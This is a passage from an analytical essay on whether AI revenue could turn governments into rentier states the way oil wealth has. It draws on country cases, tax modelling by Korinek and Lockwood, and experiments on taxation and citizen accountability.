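Rulers who do not need taxes from their citizens may still look after them, as the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggests. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, both had a single autocrat from that decade on, and both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos expanded Oman's public services quickly, and by 2010 its child mortality was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average. Under Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still worse than the average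 for sub-Saharan Africa.

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which did not earn much from oil until the 1990s, whereas Oman was exporting it by the late 1960s. But with oil income of $8,000 per person, Equatorial Guinea could have built many clinics in fifteen years.

Oman's history fits Eibl and Hertog's (2023) explanation that rulers provide welfare because they fear revolt. Qaboos took power in 1970 during a Marxist-led rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and welfare was one of his responses to it.

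So rents alone do not determine how people live. A forecast of mass poverty under AI also requires a claim about what rulers will have to fear. Drago and Laine claim that automated repression would end the threat of revolt.

### Democracies that came before the oil

Norway had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905 when it found oil in the late 1960s. It had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It put the money into a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its democracy did not suffer. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic, as Norway was, did not.

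One reason may be that someone could restrain the government. Masi and colleagues (2024) find that rents from concentrated resources weaken a state's ability to raise revenue, but not where political institutions limit the executive's power. A government that keeps collecting other taxes still depends partly on the people who pay them.

Guyana is a harder test, because its democracy was fragile and its windfall enormous. ExxonMobil announced a vast offshore oil discovery there in 2015, and production began in December 2019. The country has about 800,000 people, and its GDP per person has tripled. In December 2018 the government lost a no-confidence motion by one vote. The constitution required an election within 90 days, but the government put it off for more than a year. After the election, officials aligned with the government altered the count, and the president conceded only after five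 months of pressure at home and abroad.

Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, think that this was neither a resource curse nor a "presource curse", in which the mere prospect of riches makes rulers cling to office, although it looks like a textbook case. They interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other observers, most of whom thought that oil might have added to the temptation but had not created it. A former auditor general told them that "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same". Guyanese politics divides largely between voters of Indian and of African descent, and the party list with the most votes takes the presidency. Both main parties had tried to hold on to power by questionable means before, and the party that lost in 2020 had a history of rigging elections.

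They also looked for the usual mechanisms and did not find them. Police spending grew more slowly than the overall budget. The share of workers in public jobs rose only from 22 per cent in late 2017 to 23 per cent in early 2021, whereas 80 to 90 per cent of working Kuwaitis and Emiratis have such jobs.

But early 2021 was barely a year after Guyana began producing oil, too soon to rule out a rentier state. Since then the government has loosened the limits on spending from its oil fund and announced free university tuition, cheaper electricity and cash grants, and in 2025 it won re-election with a larger majority. Rentier-state theory would predict spending like this, but so would almost any theory of how governments win elections. Guyana shows that a country can find oil and have a democratic crisis at the same time for separate reasons, but it does not yet show that oil is harmless to a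 weak democracy.

The oil record gives more reason to worry that AI will help autocracies survive than that it will cause old democracies to collapse. In a 2013 review of the research, Ross wrote that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. An autocracy with large revenues from AI might stay autocratic when it would otherwise have democratised, and this would be easy to overlook because there would be no visible change.

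Drago and Laine do not find Norway reassuring, because few states are as democratic or as free of corruption, and because 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row in which freedom declined around the world. But a state may not need to be as democratic as Norway to remain democratic after finding resource wealth. When Botswana discovered major diamond deposits in 1967, it was much less democratic than Norway and roughly as democratic as Guyana was in 2015, and its democracy did not decline either.

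There is a stronger reason for caution about Norway, which is that it never stopped needing Norwegians to work and pay tax.

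## How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Most oil states own their oil, sell it abroad and keep the proceeds. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government gets a share of the revenue only if it manages to tax them. These companies also face competition, and many of their customers are domestic. Some of these differences make a rentier state less likely, while others mainly change who would collect the rent.

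### Private owners

The objection about ownership comes from *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), in which the political scientists Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argued that the harm from oil depends on who owns it. They compared five Soviet successor states that started out with similar institutions. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their oil and gas under state control, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan relied heavily on foreign companies, and Russia sold most of its oil industry to Russian businessmen.

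A government that owns the oil can spend the proceeds without bargaining with anyone. If the country's citizens own the oil through private companies, the government has to tax people who have the means to resist. Both sides then gain from clear rules, because the companies want to know what they will owe and the government wants to be sure of getting it. Jones Luong and Weinthal credited such bargaining with much of the improvement in Russia's tax code around 2000.

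On this view, a private AI industry might push governments towards better tax systems. That would also fit the finding that oil did little harm to democracy before the nationalisations of the 1970s. But Jones Luong and Weinthal were explaining how governments tax and spend, not how democratic they are, and Russia became less democratic even as its tax code improved. Private ownership did not last there. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and by the end of 2004 a state company had acquired its main production business. A government that wanted AI revenue could take over private AI companies in the same way.

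The opposite danger is that the owners capture the government. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine call AI companies the new rentiers, because every other business would pay them for work it used to hire people to do. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, links the industry's spending on computing to a growing interest in regulatory capture, meaning influence over its own regulators. A company with $10 billion in data centres cannot move them if the government turns hostile, so it has good reason to keep the government friendly.

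The economist Paul Krugman thinks this danger is greater because AI arrived when America was already strongly oligarchic, with wealth far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He thinks the steep taxes and strict regulation of the mid-twentieth century would probably have contained the damage.

Rival AI companies may find it harder to control a government than a single national oil company would, but they all want low taxes. If they got them, the state would receive little of the rent and so would not be a rentier state in Beblawi's sense. Citizens might not notice much difference, because the people with power over them would still not depend on them for income.

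### Do taxes make citizens more demanding?

One objection is that the fiscal contract might still protect citizens if AI money reaches the state as tax. This objection, which also comes from oil research, assumes that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes than when it spends a windfall. Several experiments have tested that assumption.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) studied 1,863 people in Indonesia during a public awareness campaign about local government. The campaign led some of them to think of the government's money as taxes and others as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor and punish the government, according to the Center for Global Development's summary of the study. The effects were small, between 1 and 5 percentage points. A later team used Paler's data to check eight of the paper's claims and reproduced seven, according to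 FORRT's register of replications.

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a real tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent property-tax collectors door to door in neighbourhoods that Weigel chose at random from the city's 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or send in an evaluation of its work, an increase of 31 per cent. Most of them had not paid the tax, so the collectors' visits themselves may have mattered. The visits also seem to have convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought.

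The evidence from Ghana and Uganda is weaker. *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments there, designed mainly to compare oil with foreign aid, though five also included taxes. In two large surveys, interviewers told people that the government would soon receive a large sum and named its source. They then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or give part of their interview fee to a watchdog group. People were no more likely to act when the money came from taxes.

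*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), from the same project, suggests two reasons for this result. People may not notice how much value-added tax they pay because it is hidden in prices, and many feel that oil and aid money belongs to them.

The other three experiments that included taxes were laboratory games. One player, the leader, divided ten coins between herself and another player, the citizen. The citizen could then pay one coin to make the leader lose four. In some games the researchers described the ten coins as oil or aid money. In the tax version they gave the citizen ten coins, took five back as tax and doubled those five to make the leader's fund. Citizens who had paid tax demanded a larger share to leave the leader unpunished, but the difference was modest.

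The sixth experiment did not include taxes. Interviewers told some Ugandans how much oil or aid money the government had received, including the amount per household. This made them no less likely to demand accountability than people who were not told.

All these studies taxed ordinary people or asked them to think about taxes, and none tested a tax on companies. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, most citizens would pay none themselves, and their position would be closer to that of the players who divided oil money. The fiscal contract might still operate, but the companies would gain the say because they would be the taxpayers. In early modern Europe, too, the larger taxpayers won a share in decisions.

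Citizens might still regard AI revenue as theirs, as many Ghanaians and Ugandans regard oil money. *Owning It*, by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, argues that this sense of ownership makes people demand more of their government. But its experiments measure only how willing people are to complain. A ruler who does not need their taxes can ignore complaints more easily, because citizens gain little leverage by refusing to pay.

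### Competition and mobile capital

A forum commenter objected to an early version of the intelligence-curse argument, saying that AI companies cannot rely on rent. Oil stays in the ground until its owner wants it, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. This fits OpenAI so far, which has lost money throughout its years as a commercial company. If competition stays strong, most of the gains will go to the businesses and people who use AI, and a state may have little rent to fund itself with.

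The objection is less reassuring for workers, because competition makes AI cheaper, and cheaper AI replaces people faster. Rents may also come from other sources. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, mention land, radio spectrum, rare-earth deposits and unique datasets, and they think the AI industry itself could become concentrated enough to earn monopoly profits.

Korinek and Lockwood, both economists, also calculate how much a government could raise by taxing work as AI takes over more of it. In their model, the most it can collect, as a share of output, is

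s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is labour's share of output and ε measures how much less people work when taxes take more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of output, the limit is about 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent, the limit falls to less than 10 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of this revenue with taxes on consumption, as long as people rather than AI systems do most of the consuming. The United States collects about a quarter of its GDP in tax, and raising all of it from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

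Everyone would then still pay tax, but people living on a government stipend would be paying with the government's own money. Someone who received $1,000 and spent it all would return about $273 in tax, so the government would in effect have given them $727. They could not put much pressure on the government by refusing to pay, so taxing everyone might not preserve the fiscal contract.

Economists generally prefer to tax rents because a company will still invest if it keeps just enough profit to make the investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood write that governments could tax pure AI rents at close to 100 per cent. But it is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. A company that makes large profits after a decade of losses may be collecting a monopoly rent, or it may be earning the reward for a risk that ruined most of its competitors.

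Capital mobility makes the rich less afraid of democracy, as Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), but it also leaves governments with less to tax. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), Boix expects AI to strain advanced democracies by widening inequality, but thinks economic growth and government action may soften the effect.

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country that uses AI owned abroad, such as Britain using American models. The rent from AI, set at about an eighth of output, leaves the country as licence fees. Corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on AI usage largely fail to capture it. Only a levy at the source captures it, such as a tax on the AI company's sales in the country or on the fees as they leave. Foreign owners eventually hold about 70 per cent of the country's capital. These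 figures depend on the model's assumptions, and Wossnig considers the assumed rent cautious.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt their surcharge on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, soon, while those governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Wossnig reports several objections to such taxes. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices have also been falling so fast that a fixed tax per token could soon exceed the token's price.

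The comparison with oil fits some countries better than others. The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, could receive AI income from abroad, and Beblawi considered foreign rent essential to a rentier state. Countries that import AI could lose revenue from taxes on work and get little in return.

Oil states also depend less on customers at home than AI companies do. Saudi Arabia can sell oil to Japan however poor Saudis are, but AI companies sell to businesses that sell to households, which should give them some interest in what households can afford. Drago and Laine reply that states, companies and very rich people could trade mainly with one another, in land, energy, chips and robots. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, also thinks in *The AI curse* (2026) that an automated economy could find customers through exports, government purchases,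 credit or payments to households. He is more worried that people living on such payments would have nothing to withhold.

### Drago and Laine's revenue test

Drago and Laine say it would be a warning sign if AI companies supplied as large a share of a government's revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia. That share is about 30 per cent in Norway, and Saudi Arabia's had fallen to about 60 per cent by 2024, according to its finance ministry. Corporate income tax has recently supplied about a tenth of US federal revenue, and AI companies pay only part of that tax.

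By this test, the rich democracies are far from becoming rentier states. They also still have their main tax base, labor income. Korinek and Lockwood put capital's share of output at about a third, so most income goes to workers.

However, AI companies' share of government revenue could wrongly suggest that a country has become like an oil state. Suppose AI companies pay $50 billion of a government's $1,000 billion in revenue, or 5 per cent. If mass unemployment then cut total revenue to $200 billion and the companies still paid $50 billion, their share would rise to 25 per cent, close to oil's share in Norway. But the government would be much poorer and no less dependent on its citizens. The comparison with an oil state makes sense only if total revenue also holds up.

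The test could also miss a real change, because a government that funded itself as Korinek and Lockwood propose would report mostly consumption taxes even if AI did nearly all the work. Some AI income is already hard to identify in government accounts, because governments tax AI engineers' salaries and shareholders' gains as personal income.

### Votes and building permits

Citizens of a democracy can still vote even if the economy no longer needs their work. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, expects them to use that power if AI takes their jobs. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in his newsletter Free Systems in 2026, he cites recent estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the American president's party by about one point. He guesses that a serious backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two points and people blamed AI.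 A two-point swing in the vote would have changed the result of the 2024 presidential election.

When Hall wrote in spring 2026, the backlash had not begun. In a Fox News poll that let people name any issue as the most important, at most 1 per cent named AI. The estimates he cites come mostly from ordinary downturns, in which jobs and growth fall together, whereas AI might destroy jobs during a boom. Hall thinks voters shut out of a boom would be furious, and that the anger would spread well beyond the unemployed, since people also judge the economy by how their friends and neighbours are doing.

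Oil states offer no precedent for withdrawing services from a newly unemployed middle class. One forum commenter pointed out that it is easier never to build a school than to close one that people already use. A government that tried to cut these services would face people who knew exactly what they had lost. Their votes would protect them only while elections remained free, and people in autocracies would not have that protection.

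OpenAI and Anthropic have published ideas for sharing the gains from AI, including public wealth funds. Hall doubts that companies can settle in advance how to share those gains, because lasting social bargains have usually come from pressure by the people affected. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist senator Huey Long was demanding something more radical. Hall would rather have AI companies publish better data on job losses and commit to payments that begin if unemployment passes an agreed level.

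Holmes sees another source of leverage for residents in data centres, which require land, water, electricity and local permission. Residents can refuse an AI company a site even if they have no influence over its models. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it.

Governments can get around such refusals. Holmes lists compulsory purchase of land, federal laws that override local planning decisions, and emergency powers over the electricity grid. Companies can also look for a more welcoming county or country. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, but a developer can compare many sites before it builds. Each refusal, however, makes permission from the remaining communities more valuable.

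Some forum commenters worry less about leverage because AI could make supporting everyone so cheap that a few generous owners would be enough. That may be true, but people would then depend on the owners' continued goodwill. Holmes writes that rights would become "favors, held at the pleasure of those who grant them". He wants residents to bargain for a share of the gains while companies still need their permission.
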